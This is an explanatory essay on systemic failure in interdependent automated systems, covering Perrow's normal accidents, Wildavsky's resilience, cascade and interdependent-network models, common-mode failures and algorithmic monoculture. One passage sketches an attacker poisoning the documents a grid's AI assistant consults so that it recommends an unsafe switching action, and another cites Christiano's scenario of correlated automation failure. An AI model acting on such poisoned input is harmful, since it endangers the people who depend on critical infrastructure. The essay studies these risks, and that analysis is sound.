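# Systemic failure in interdependent automated systems, and whether it can be learned from afterwards

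## The two claims and the terms they use

A systemic failure disables a large part of a system, not only the component where it began. Most failures are more local. A car crash harms the people in and around a few cars, while traffic elsewhere carries on. Because crashes are local and frequent, engineers and lawmakers could gradually learn from them how to make roads safer. A failure in a shared network can spread much further. On 13 November 2026, a fault in the network that carries radio and radar data between US air traffic facilities led the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs the country's air traffic control, to stop departures nationwide. The stop lasted about five hours, according to CBS News' *FAA lifts nationwide ground stop that disrupted thousands of flights* (2026). Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights that day, according to FAA figures reported in Scribner's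 *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026).

One argument about how to deal with failures of this second kind makes two claims. The scope claim is that as people automate more of the world, and its systems come to depend on one another, a single failure can do wider damage. The learning claim is that people still do best to wait for failures, learn from them and adjust. The grounding of a whole country's flights is the sort of event people should expect if the scope claim is true, while road safety is the model case for the learning claim.

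### Basic terms

The *scope* of a failure is how many people, organisations or functions it harms. A flat tyre on the way to work affects one household, while a broken signal outside a city's main station affects every commuter on the line. Whether a failure counts as systemic depends on its scope relative to the system being considered, so one event can be systemic at one level and trivial at another. If a faulty toaster trips the main switch and cuts power to the whole house, the failure is systemic for the house but not for the town's electricity grid.

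*Automation* is the transfer of a task from a person to a machine. Examples include a lift with buttons in place of an attendant and a program that approves loans. Most automation has nothing to do with AI research, as the economist Robin Hanson remarked in AI Impacts' September 2019 interview, *Conversation with Robin Hanson*.

Systems are *interdependent* when they need one another's output, or a shared supplier, to work. A shop's card reader needs the phone network, the phone masts need electricity, and the power company needs the phone network to reach its repair crews. Two cafés that never deal with each other are also interdependent if they buy their bread from the same bakery.

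*Learning ex post* (after the fact) means letting failures happen, then finding their causes and changing the system, as when a town puts traffic lights at a junction after the third collision there. *Precaution ex ante* (before the fact) means predicting and preventing failures, as when an inspector checks the wiring of a new house before anyone moves in. In practice the two mix, since the inspector's checklist is based on what people learned from earlier house fires. The dispute is about problems for which nobody has such a checklist yet.

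### Scope and probability

How often failures happen and how much harm each one does are separate quantities, and automation can lower one while raising the other. Suppose a hundred towns each run their own ambulance dispatch desk, and each desk goes down on one day in a hundred. Over a thousand days, the towns will have about a thousand outages in total. More than five desks will hardly ever be down on the same day, and a neighbouring town can usually take the calls. Now suppose all hundred towns move to one automated dispatch system, which is ten times as reliable and goes down on one day in a thousand. Over the same period, they should expect one outage, which will hit all hundred towns at once.

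By the usual measure, probability multiplied by scope, the towns are better off, because they lose about a hundred town-days of service instead of a thousand. But on their worst day, all of them now lose service instead of a handful, and no neighbour is left to help. So evidence that automation has made failures rarer does not refute the scope claim, and a spectacular outage does not show that automation has done more harm than good. The change also affects how much anyone can learn, because the shared system gives the towns one outage to study, whereas the separate desks gave them about a thousand, most of them minor.

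Air traffic radio has both kinds of failure. When a single frequency goes out, controllers switch to a backup, which the FAA says seldom takes more than 60 seconds. Scribner points out that these backups reduce the danger much less when an outage affects many facilities at once.

### The scope claim in premises

1. Automation removes slack and human checks. A person who does a task by hand can pause, notice something odd or find another way to do it, and a machine that replaces the person often leaves no room for any of this.
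2. Interdependence carries failures onward. When one system stops, the systems that need its output are in trouble too.
3. Shared components fail together. Systems that rely on the same part, program or supplier can all stop at once, even if none of them has any effect on the others.
4. So, as automation and interdependence grow and more systems share components, the scope of a single failure grows.

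The sociologist Dean Curran defends the premise about slack in TechCentral's *Systemic risk in the age of AI* (2025). Curran argues that digital companies make datasets, platforms and firms more dependent on one another while buying up competitors and removing the analogue alternatives that people could fall back on. Curran compares this with the years before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks borrowed so heavily that they had little money left to cover losses. The analogy is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how much slack has been lost.

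Premises 2 and 3 describe different mechanisms. In a cascade, each failure causes further failures. Christiano (2019), in *What failure looks like*, imagines a cascade among automated systems in which a local shock makes a few of them malfunction, their errors enlarge the disturbance, and more systems then fail as they face conditions unlike any in their training. In a common-mode failure, one shared cause makes several components fail at once, without one failure triggering the next. The security writer Bruce Schneier (2023) raises this kind of failure in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, where he worries that AI and robotics are open to "class breaks", flaws that let an attacker defeat every system of a given type.

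The premises are tendencies, not laws. A separate fuse for the kitchen is also automation, and it stops a fault in the toaster from affecting the rest of the house. Designers can include such barriers, so the scope claim depends on whether people actually add barriers and spare capacity as fast as they add connections. Some writers suspect that they cannot keep up. In *Systemic Existential Risk*, Manheim hypothesizes that a certain type of complexity makes societies fragile, and that this fragility might even be inevitable.

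### The learning claim in premises

1. Most failures start small and recur, so people meet mild versions of a problem before they meet a severe one.
2. Nobody can know the details that matter for preventing a failure until there are concrete systems to study.
3. Those who make, own and use a system bear most of the cost when it fails, so they have reason to find the cause and fix it.
4. So people should mostly wait for failures, learn from them and adjust.

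Hanson holds all three premises. He told AI Impacts that most things that go wrong in systems do so on a small scale and fairly often. In *AI Risk Again* (2023), he adds that efforts at control work best when they draw on experience with systems already in use. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that when an AI's values turn out wrong, the harm falls mostly on the organisations that made it and their customers.

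The conclusion includes the word "mostly" because Hanson offers waiting as a default and grants that there could be exceptions. He would still keep some people, perhaps a hundred, thinking about what might go wrong, if only so that someone can tell when it is time to do more. He also accepts one common form of precaution in advance. The designers of a nuclear plant, for example, go through everything that could break, singly and in pairs, and change the design accordingly. Hanson argues that they can do this only because they have a particular design to examine.

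Of the three premises, the argument for waiting depends mostly on the one about small beginnings. The premise about unknown details cannot support waiting by itself, because not knowing the details in advance is a reason to wait only where early failures do little harm. The writer Nassim Taleb uses the term "black swan" for an unexpected event that has extreme effects and is hard to predict. Kolt (2024) applies the term to AI, and its examples include malfunctions in systems that control critical infrastructure. A black swan fits the premise about unknown details, but someone who waits for one in order to learn from it gets the lesson only when the disaster happens.

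### Where the claims come from

The scope claim goes back to the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are bound to happen in systems that are both complex and *tightly coupled*, meaning that they have little slack in time, stock or substitutes.

The learning claim owes most to the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. Both men were reacting in part to the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. Within days, Wildavsky wrote a letter to *American Scientist*, *Trial Without Error* (1979), asking whether the accident had refuted his thesis that "No Risk is the Highest Risk of All". He thought it had not, because mistakes and accidents suggested to him only that risk is part of life.

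Wildavsky's later book, *Searching for Safety*, set out two basic ways to manage risk, "trial and error, and trial without error" (quoted in *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on Wildavsky). He called precaution ex ante *anticipation* and contrasted it with *resilience*, the capacity to absorb a failure, recover and do better next time. That capacity allows people to learn ex post, among other things. Wildavsky held that resilience is usually the better strategy, but he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm. *When Safety Becomes Dangerous*, Reason's review of the book, describes the process he favoured, in which very many people make small forays into the unknown, some of them come to harm, and society builds up a knowledge of hazards.

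Hanson carried the same patient attitude over to AI, but he did not combine it with the claim that automation makes failures wider. In the 2019 interview, he never says that automation or interdependence increases the scope of failures. When he brings up automation towards the end, he is talking about jobs, and about ratings of how automated some 800 kinds of work in the United States have been over twenty years. The rest of the closing discussion is about brains, insects, computing power and whose forecasts to trust.

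Hanson had a good opportunity to join the two claims earlier that year, when he replied to Christiano in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019). He quotes Christiano's warning about a "correlated automation failure", in which many automated systems go wrong together and people cannot recover. He responds that economists who study agents, the people one pays to act on one's behalf, have not found smarter agents to be more troublesome, and that it is too early to work on the problem anyway. He does not discuss whether automated systems might fail together. The joint argument is therefore a reconstruction from separate writers, and its weaknesses are not necessarily Hanson's.

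### The tension between them

The scope claim is about how large a failure can get, while the learning claim depends on failures being small when they first appear. The more convincing the scope claim becomes, the harder it is to rely on the learning claim. If three hundred hospitals use three hundred different record systems, a bad software update appears in one hospital and the other 299 have a warning. But if they all use the same system and install the update overnight, the first failure they see affects all of them.

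Hanson acknowledges this dependence. He told AI Impacts that people can wait for actual car crashes because each crash is small, local and kills few people, and that the key question about AI is how far the feared scenarios depart from that pattern. In *AI Risk Again* he expects humanity to survive the occasional loss of control over an AI venture, provided each venture is only a small part of the world. The scope claim, if true, is a reason to doubt that such conditions will continue to hold. It bears on company size only indirectly, because a small supplier whose product is built into everyone else's systems can do damage far out of proportion to its own size.

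The premise about incentives is also weaker here. A firm whose delivery software fails loses its own deliveries, but a firm whose fault stops work at thousands of other organisations may bear only a small part of the total cost, and so has less reason to spend money on finding the next fault. Hanson (2022), in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, recognises the general problem, noting that people care whether others lose control of planes or nuclear power plants, and looks to liability and insurance to deal with it.

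Wildavsky had seen the difficulty before he wrote his book. In *The Prophylactic Presidency*, Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) describe most decisions as reactions to what has already happened, and find this adequate as long as people can cope with the results. But if the slightest error could spread through the whole system and end in catastrophe, they write, people would have to anticipate the difficulties they could not recover from. They did not think this would be easy, because the possible disasters are potentially limitless and a society can exhaust itself guarding against all of them.

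Their test is whether recovery is possible, not how far a failure spreads, which leaves some room to hold both claims. People can still learn from a very wide failure that does bearable harm. After the grounding of November 2026, for instance, the FAA learned ex post from a nationwide failure and disabled the suspect function on about 60 similar routers. Widely connected systems may also produce many near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not, which people can study instead of disasters. Learning ex post becomes impossible only after an irreversible failure, when nobody can restore the earlier state or the ability to correct the error.

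Christiano's scenario in *What failure looks like* ends in a failure of that kind, and smaller failures may not give warning of it. He suggests that people may not manage to respond seriously to the danger until they have had a clear warning, and that if they are good at stopping small failures early, they may never have a medium-sized failure to warn them. On this view, a society could learn from every minor fault and steadily improve its record, yet have less and less evidence about a failure it could not survive.

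## How one failure spreads to others

At Three Mile Island, four failures happened together and melted more than half of the reactor's core. The operators could easily have handled any one of them alone. Perrow describes the accident in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory. Three of the failures had happened before, and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The instrument readings were correct but misleading, and the operators made things worse by following their training. Perrow thinks the whole core could have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident had not seen what was wrong.

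Perrow uses the term *system accident* for an accident in which several failures, often small ones, interact in a way that nobody foresaw. He called his 1984 book *Normal Accidents* because such accidents come from the way the system is built, however hard people try to prevent them, and not because they are frequent.

### Complexity and coupling

Perrow's explanation rests on two properties. One is *interactive complexity*, his term for parts affecting one another in ways designers and operators did not foresee. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex because trouble in one stage can appear where nobody expects it. Perrow calls an assembly line linear because a fault halfway along may hold up the work but does not combine with another fault near the end to create a problem that is hard to understand.

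The other property is coupling. A tightly coupled system has little slack and its steps have to follow a fixed order, while a loosely coupled one lets people wait, change the order or find another way. A system can have either property without the other, so a chart of the two has four cells.

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear power plant |
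| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can tell what has happened but may be unable to stop the damage from spreading. A university is full of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can teach an absent lecturer's class, and a dean can reverse a bad decision. In a nuclear plant, the operators may not understand what is happening or have time to find out.

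It is also hard to decide who should be in charge of such a plant. Because it is tightly coupled, it needs central control: responses have to be fast, and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But because it is also complex, decisions need to be left to the operators on the spot, who can best make sense of a strange combination of small faults. Perrow found no clear way to do both, short of a massive redesign that would make the system less efficient.

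A system's position on the chart can change. Jet engines are simpler than piston engines, and separation rules and narrow routes made air traffic less tightly coupled by keeping aircraft apart. Perrow says almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become more linear or more loosely coupled. But he also thought the number of risky systems was growing, and he wanted society to abandon, sharply scale back or redesign those whose possible catastrophes were large enough.

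### Why safety devices can make things worse

Suppose the owner of a boiler with one thermometer adds a second, and a switch that shuts the boiler down if the two disagree. This protects against a broken thermometer. But a fault in the new thermometer or the switch can also stop the boiler, and an operator who sees two different readings has to work out which to believe.

The number of possible interactions grows faster than the number of parts. Ten parts form 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Adding two safety devices raises those counts to 66 and 220. The nuclear designers Hanson describes, who check everything that could break singly and in pairs, would have 21 more pairs to check and would still miss an accident like Three Mile Island, which took four failures.

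Sometimes a safety device starts the accident. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

Dulac and colleagues accept this argument about backups and added protection systems, but they think Perrow's conclusion was too pessimistic because he considered only such redundancy. They regard it as among the most expensive and least effective ways to make a system safe. Engineers can also replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable. Some measures, such as lifeboats, work even if nobody has predicted the cause of the accident.

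This objection weakens the claim that accidents are inevitable, but much of Perrow's diagnosis still holds. His own examples of safer design, such as keeping aircraft apart, are the kind Dulac and colleagues recommend. Whether owners will pay for simplicity and slack remains in dispute. Perrow doubts it and points out that American power companies scaled up a small naval reactor for economies of scale, although Canada had a reportedly more forgiving but much less efficient design.

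### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

Perrow placed systems on his chart by judgement, so his placements are hard for anyone else to check. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the concepts are too ill-defined to make clear which accidents the theory covers. Even sympathetic writers use the terms differently. Dulac and colleagues write that tight coupling leads to interactive complexity, yet Perrow's chart shows the dam as tightly coupled and linear.

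Hopkins also says that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and Perrow largely agrees. He thinks failures of single components, which people could have prevented, are vastly more common than system accidents. He even excludes the disasters at Bhopal and Chernobyl, which he attributes to large, avoidable mistakes.

It also seems that no evidence could count against the theory. Silvast and Kelman (2013) point out in *Is the Normal Accidents perspective falsifiable?* that a long record without a system accident does not exclude one tomorrow. An analyst can also draw the boundary of the system so that a given event does or does not qualify as a system accident. Silvast and Kelman still recommend that designers and operators take the theory into account, since society keeps building systems as if the theory were false.

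Researchers have partly answered the measurement objection, mainly by counting things in one industry at a time. *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (Sammarco, 2005) describes Frederick Wolf's index for oil refineries. Wolf treated a refinery as a set of processing units, pipes and junctions, and estimated how many states it could be in. Refineries with high complexity and tight coupling had more fires, explosions and accidental releases of hazardous material.

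Wolf (2002) later analyzed 70 American refineries in *Normal accident theory validated* and found a statistically significant link between a refinery's resources and how often it had accidental releases. He suggests that tight coupling may come from managers' budgets as well as from the process itself.

These results support Perrow less strongly than they might seem to. An index based on the number of units and pipes tends to be higher for bigger refineries, and a refinery with more pipes has more places to leak. Some correlation would therefore be likely even if unforeseen interactions played no part.

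Sammarco tried to measure complexity in computer systems. Thirty-two volunteers used a simpler and a more complex version of a simulated lighting controller. In one task, the median rating for predictability was 4.4 out of 5 for the simpler version and 2.4 for the more complex one. Five of fifteen measures of the system's internal structure correlated with how predictable, observable and usable people found it.

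The experiment shows that it is possible to measure some of what makes a system confusing before building it. However, Sammarco measured impressions of a single system rather than accidents, and warns that his numbers cannot be used to predict outcomes. Nobody can yet use this kind of work to compare a refinery, a hospital and a cloud computing service on the same scale.

### What automation changes

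Coupling depends on how fast a failure spreads compared with how fast people can react. A machine that makes decisions in milliseconds therefore tightens the coupling even if the connections stay the same. Automation also lets managers cut the staff, stock and waiting time that a slower process needed.

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) noted that a designer who sees operators as unreliable and tries to eliminate them still leaves them the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. Typically, the operator has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

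Taking over from an automated system requires skills that deteriorate without practice. An experienced operator brings an industrial process to a new level smoothly and with few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it swing back and forth. Someone who used to run the process by hand but has only watched it since may be inexperienced again. That person will have to take over when something is wrong and the job calls for more skill than usual.

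Operators who only watch an automated process also know less about its current state. Bainbridge reports that people who ran plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who must suddenly take over has no time to do this.

Studies of attention have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. An automated system can also mask a developing fault by correcting for its effects until they are beyond its control. In Perrow's terms, this tightens the coupling and also adds complexity, because the operator gets less direct information about the process.

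Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. But a simulator cannot reproduce a fault that nobody knows about. The most reliable systems may need the most training, since their operators hardly ever have to step in. In the earlier example of a hundred towns sharing one ambulance dispatch system, the staff would have only one outage in a thousand days to practise on.

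Bainbridge thinks people cannot usefully intervene in failures that develop within seconds. She says the automatic response must be reliable, and that nobody should build the plant if this is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. Her argument draws on studies of skill and attention, not accident statistics, so it explains why human takeovers can go wrong but not how often they do.

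### AI on Perrow's chart

Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, rated the AI systems of the time as complex but not yet tightly coupled. The systems were complex because nobody could tell from a model's inner workings how it would respond to a new input, and loosely coupled because few products passed the output of one model to another. The researchers expected the coupling to tighten as companies connected models to one another and to cars, credit cards and household devices. For a language model that helps to drive a car, they suggested a screen that asks the user to confirm an operation, which would loosen the coupling somewhat.

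They also add two properties to Perrow's. AI is easily available, so its failures can start almost anywhere, whereas few people can build a reactor. It is also incomplete, meaning that a model works only up to some level of accuracy and may do badly in unfamiliar conditions. Their historical case is less secure, because they say that Chernobyl unfolded very much as Perrow outlined, but Perrow himself denies that it was a system accident.

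Systems have since become more tightly coupled. In *SoK*, a review of research on AI in critical infrastructure, Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues (2026) describe AI systems that use software tools and support or automate decisions in sectors such as energy, water and health care. They warn that failures that once took hours to spread between physical systems may spread between automated ones too fast for anyone to intervene. Protective AI systems could also react to one another and amplify a disturbance instead of damping it.

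In one imagined case, an attacker tampers with the documents that an electricity grid's AI assistant consults. The assistant recommends an unsafe but plausible switching action, and an operator under time pressure accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information, which delays the repair.

Evidence for this kind of spread is still sparse, according to a review by Thapa and colleagues, who say such cascades are hard to observe. Of the 226 sources they kept, they classed 23 as bearing on spread between systems, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attack and defence.

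Perrow's warning about safety devices also applies to AI. Developers sometimes add a component that explains why a model made an error. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, Williams and Yampolskiy (2021) compare this with Three Mile Island, where conflicting readings from two pressure gauges added to the confusion. They argue that an AI that reports only that something has gone wrong is easier to fix than one that gives a misleading explanation. They still consider explanations useful if people can limit the errors in them or know when to doubt them.

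*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) also uses the theory to distinguish isolated failures, where the harm matches the fault, from system failures, where harm can come from interactions even if no particular component has failed. A chatbot that invents facts and misinforms its users is an isolated failure. Making the chatbot more accurate would help with that but might do little about harm that arises from interactions between systems.

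None of this shows that a given AI product is in the dangerous cell of the chart. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies Perrow to a particular deployment has to describe the interactions that matter there. A program that drafts letters for a clerk to check is loosely coupled to the rest of the office, however complex its model is.

### The simplest cascade

Perrow's chart gives no estimate of how far a failure will spread. The simplest way to get one is to suppose that each failure causes R further failures on average. The first failure then causes R others, which cause R² more, and so on. The expected total, including the first failure, is 1 + R + R² + R³ + ..., which equals 1/(1 − R) if R is less than 1.

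Suppose each component has ten dependants, and each dependant has a 5% chance of failing when that component fails. R is then 0.5, and the expected total is 2. With eighteen dependants, R is 0.9 and the total is 10. With twenty, R reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite answer. Slack lowers R. If backup supplies halve the 5% chance, R with twenty dependants falls back to 0.5.

The averages leave out most of what happens. The table below assumes that each failure has many small, independent chances of causing another, so the number it causes follows a Poisson distribution.

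| R | Expected total of failures | Share of cascades that stop at the first failure | Chance of 1,000 failures or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 61% | practically zero |
| 0.9 | 10 | 41% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 37% | about 1 in 60 |

At R = 0.99, more than half of all cascades end after one or two failures, but a few enormous ones raise the average to 100. A distribution like this has a *heavy tail*, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but much more common than under a bell curve.

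The tail becomes heavy as R approaches 1 because cascades take longer to die out. When R is 0.5, 50 simultaneous failures cause about 25 more, then about 12, and the cascade soon dies out. When R is 0.99, 50 failures cause about 50 more, so a cascade that has grown large by chance tends to stay large for many rounds. At exactly R = 1, the probability of reaching a given size falls only with the square root of that size. About 8% of cascades reach 100 failures, and about 0.8% reach 10,000.

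When R is below 1, the tail follows this pattern up to a size of very roughly 2/(1 − R)², after which the probabilities drop much faster. That limit is about 200 failures at R = 0.9 and 20,000 at R = 0.99. So if R rises enough to make the average cascade ten times larger, the largest plausible cascades become about a hundred times larger.

This makes it hard to learn from small failures. As R, the average number of further failures that each failure directly causes, rises from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of failures that stop at once falls only from 41% to 37%. Someone who looked at ordinary incidents one by one would hardly notice. Small failures can still give a warning if people record how many others each one directly causes and use the average to estimate R, but they would need a great many records to tell 0.9 from 0.99.

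If R is above 1, some cascades grow until they run out of components. At R = 1.1, about 18% of first failures lead to this. The model ignores repairs and gives every component the same R, but in practice one failure at a large supplier can matter more than thousands elsewhere. It also leaves out cases where two systems support each other and damage can pass back to the system it came from.

### Two networks that need each other

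*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models how failures spread between two networks that depend on each other. Its example is a power grid and a communication network. The power stations need the computers for control, and the computers need electricity from the stations. In the model, each station is paired with one computer, and neither works without the other. Within each network, random links connect the nodes (stations or computers).

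A node works only if its partner works and the node belongs to the main connected cluster of its own network.

1. An accident destroys some of the power stations at random, and their partner computers stop.
2. Some of the surviving stations have lost their links to the main cluster of the grid. They stop too, along with their partners.
3. The loss of those computers cuts other computers off from the main cluster of the communication network. These stop and take their partner stations with them.
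4. The grid breaks up further, and the process repeats until a round passes without new losses.

The simplest case is a single network, with k links per node on average, in which a fraction p of the nodes survives the accident. Each step outwards along the links from a surviving node reaches k × p surviving neighbours on average. This is the branching model again, except that here the spreading chain holds the network together. A large connected cluster exists only if k × p is greater than 1. With four links per node, an accident would have to destroy at least 75% of the nodes to break up the cluster.

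In paired networks, a surviving node keeps working only if both it and its partner are connected to the main clusters of their own networks. Let s be the chance that a surviving node has a link to the main cluster of its own network. In a single network, s = 1 − e^(−kps). In the paired networks, a neighbour's partner must also be connected, so the equation becomes s = 1 − e^(−kps²), and the share of nodes that still work at the end is p × s².

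Squaring s makes the paired networks collapse suddenly. In a single network, the main cluster shrinks gradually to nothing as more nodes fail. In the paired networks, s² is much smaller than s when s is small, so a small shared cluster cannot sustain itself, and the system keeps either a large working cluster or none.

Buldyrev and colleagues find that the paired networks survive only if k × p, the number of links per node times the fraction of nodes that survive the accident, is greater than 2.4554. (Their abstract gives 2.445, but their equations yield 2.4554.) With four links per node, destroying about 39% of the nodes is enough to make the paired networks collapse, compared with 75% for the single network. At that point, the share of nodes still working drops abruptly from about 31% to practically zero.

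A small increase in the size of the accident can therefore cause total collapse. With four links per node, destroying 35% of the stations leaves 46% of the paired system working, but destroying 40% leaves none of it working. A single network would still have 53% of its nodes working after the same 40% loss.

In the 40% case, the collapse takes about fifteen rounds. The equations give a working share of 60% at the start, then 53%, 43%, 39% and 36% after the first four rounds. When roughly 30% of the nodes are left, the losses slow to about one and a half percentage points per round, and someone watching might think that the worst was over. The losses then speed up again until no nodes work.

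Close to the threshold, even the size of the accident does not determine the outcome. When Buldyrev and colleagues simulated networks of 128,000 nodes just below the threshold, some runs ended with a large working cluster and others with complete collapse.

Interdependence also reverses the effect of hubs on how well a network survives random damage. In a single network, a few hubs with very many links make it more robust, because the damage mostly hits minor nodes. In the paired networks, a hub's partner may be a minor node that is easily cut off, and the hub then fails with it. Among paired networks with the same average number of links, those with the most unequal distribution of links were the most fragile.

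The exact thresholds apply only to the model, which has no batteries, spare generators or repair crews. Every node in the model also depends completely on one randomly chosen partner, while a real phone mast may run on its own power for some hours. In *Interdependent Networks*, Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin (2010) made only some nodes depend on the other network, and found that the collapse becomes gradual when the share of dependent nodes is below a certain level. This supports the case for partial independence, since a system can avoid a sudden collapse without cutting every tie.

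### When more connection helps

The second premise of the scope claim is that interdependence spreads failures. Not every additional connection makes things worse, however. Even in the model of Buldyrev and colleagues, links within a network help, because they give each node more ways to stay connected to the main cluster. Paired networks with almost ten links per node would withstand as much damage as a single network with four.

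Connections between networks can also help if they let one system share its burden with another. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2012), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled this using electricity grids. Each node can hold a limited load. When it reaches its limit, it sheds the load onto its neighbours, which may then reach their own limits.

Starting from two separate networks, they found that an intermediate number of links between them was safest. A few links made the largest cascades in each network less likely, because each could pass some of its excess load to the other. Too many links were harmful because more cascades spread from one network to the other, and because the new links raised the total load the system could hold, which made the largest cascades larger.

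This differs from Buldyrev and colleagues' result because the links between networks in their model are dependencies, which can only spread failure, while links in the grid model can also carry away excess load. Whether a new connection widens failures therefore depends partly on whether it gives a system a backup or a new dependency. A hospital gains a backup if it can draw power from a neighbouring grid, but it gains a dependency if it moves its patient records to a remote server and keeps no copy.

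How a failure spreads also depends on the size of the shock. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2015) study banks that lend to one another. If a bank loses money and cannot repay its debts, its creditors lose money too and may fail in turn. They found that dense connections make the system more stable when shocks are small, because many creditors share the loss, but spread the failure once shocks are large enough.

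A simplified example with ten banks shows why. Each bank can absorb a loss of £10 million and passes anything above that to its creditors. If one bank loses £45 million, it fails and passes on £35 million. If the other nine banks are all its creditors, each loses about £4 million and survives. But if the banks form a ring, in which each owes money only to the next, the whole £35 million hits one bank. It fails and passes on £25 million, and two more banks fail before the loss is small enough to absorb.

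Now suppose the first bank loses £145 million. In the dense network, each of the other nine faces a loss of £15 million, and all ten banks fail. All ten also fail in the ring. If the banks had formed two separate groups of five, one group would have failed and the other would have lost nothing.

The dense network is the most misleading of these arrangements for anyone who relies on learning after the fact. Only one bank fails in each small shock, which seems to confirm that connecting the banks was wise. The groups of five would look slightly worse, because the same small loss leaves each of the other banks in the group with less money to spare. Someone who had seen only small shocks would therefore have reason to prefer the dense network, although only the separate groups keep half the banks running after the large one.

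## Shared components and failures that happen together

In the bank examples, separate groups limit the damage because losses have to pass from one bank to the next. Separation does not help if the same cause reaches every component directly. Suppose a hospital keeps two backup generators in different buildings, with separate wiring, but fills both from one delivery of contaminated fuel. At the next power cut both fail, although neither affects the other. This is a common-mode failure, which the hospital might have prevented by buying fuel from two suppliers.

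A cascade also takes time, so someone may notice the first failures before the last ones happen. When a shared cause makes every component fail at the same moment, there are no earlier failures to notice.

### How much a backup is worth

Engineers estimate the effect of shared causes with the *beta-factor model*. It divides the failures of a component into those with a cause of their own and those with a cause that strikes all similar components at once. Beta (β) is the share of the second kind. If each component fails with probability p, the chance that all n of them fail together is roughly

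βp + ((1 − β)p)^n

The first term is the shared cause, and the second is coincidence.

If each of two generators fails once in 100 uses and their failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 uses (0.01 × 0.01). But if a tenth of each generator's failures have causes that disable both, those shared causes alone produce 10 joint failures in 10,000 uses (0.1 × 0.01). Independent failures that happen to coincide add slightly less than one (0.009 × 0.009), for a total of about 11.

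| Number of generators | All fail, per 10,000 uses, if β = 0 | If β = 5% | If β = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 1 | 5.9 | 10.8 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 5.0 | 10.0 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 5.0 | 10.0 |

If the generators failed independently, adding a third would make total failure a hundred times rarer. With β at 10%, it only reduces the figure from 10.8 to 10.0. The hospital would do better to keep two generators and remove half of the shared causes, which reduces the figure to 5.9.

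Each generator fails once in 100 uses whatever the value of β, so β can be estimated only from how often generators fail together. Such joint failures are rare. Even with β at 10%, a hospital with two power cuts a year would wait about 460 years on average for its first joint failure. Many hospitals would have to pool their records to estimate β from experience.

The model crudely assumes that a shared cause always disables every component. If some causes disable only two generators out of three, having the third helps more than the table suggests.

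### When everyone uses the same algorithm

Monoculture is wide reliance on the same component, model or method. A region that plants a single variety of potato can lose its whole crop to one disease, and critics of *algorithmic monoculture* fear a similar failure when all employers or lenders use one algorithm. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can make decisions worse even in normal times, so it does not always offer a trade-off between better everyday decisions and a larger failure when something unexpected happens.

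In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. The firms choose in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available. A firm can rank the candidates using its own recruiters, whose mistakes are independent of the other firm's, or using an algorithm that makes fewer mistakes but gives both firms the same ranking.

Suppose a firm would earn £100,000 from hiring the best of three candidates, £50,000 from the second and nothing from the third. The recruiters put the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. The table gives a firm's expected gain under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models Kleinberg and Raghavan use, in which a ranking is less likely the more pairs of candidates it puts in the wrong order.

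| | Other firm uses its recruiters | Other firm uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm uses its recruiters | £62,100 | £61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | £63,800 | £61,800 |

Each firm gains by switching to the algorithm, whatever the other firm does. But once both have switched, each expects £61,800, less than the £62,100 each expected when both relied on recruiters.

The loss comes from the second hire. If both firms use the algorithm and it wrongly ranks the best candidate last, both overlook that person. When each firm uses its own recruiters instead, they assess the candidates separately, so one firm's recruiters may correct the other's mistake. In this example, the best candidate ends up without a job 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm and 11.6% of the time when both use recruiters.

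The effect is often small. Kleinberg and Raghavan give one case in which the firms lose about 4% and another, with three firms, in which they lose about 0.2%, but they can also construct cases in which the total value of the hires is negative. A sufficiently accurate algorithm leaves both firms better off, and under some assumptions about how rankings go wrong, sharing one does no harm. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on the loss in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare there.

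Even a small loss of this kind is a problem for learning afterwards, because nothing alerts the firms to it. Neither firm finds out how good the candidates it missed were, and each can correctly confirm that the algorithm is more accurate than its own recruiters.

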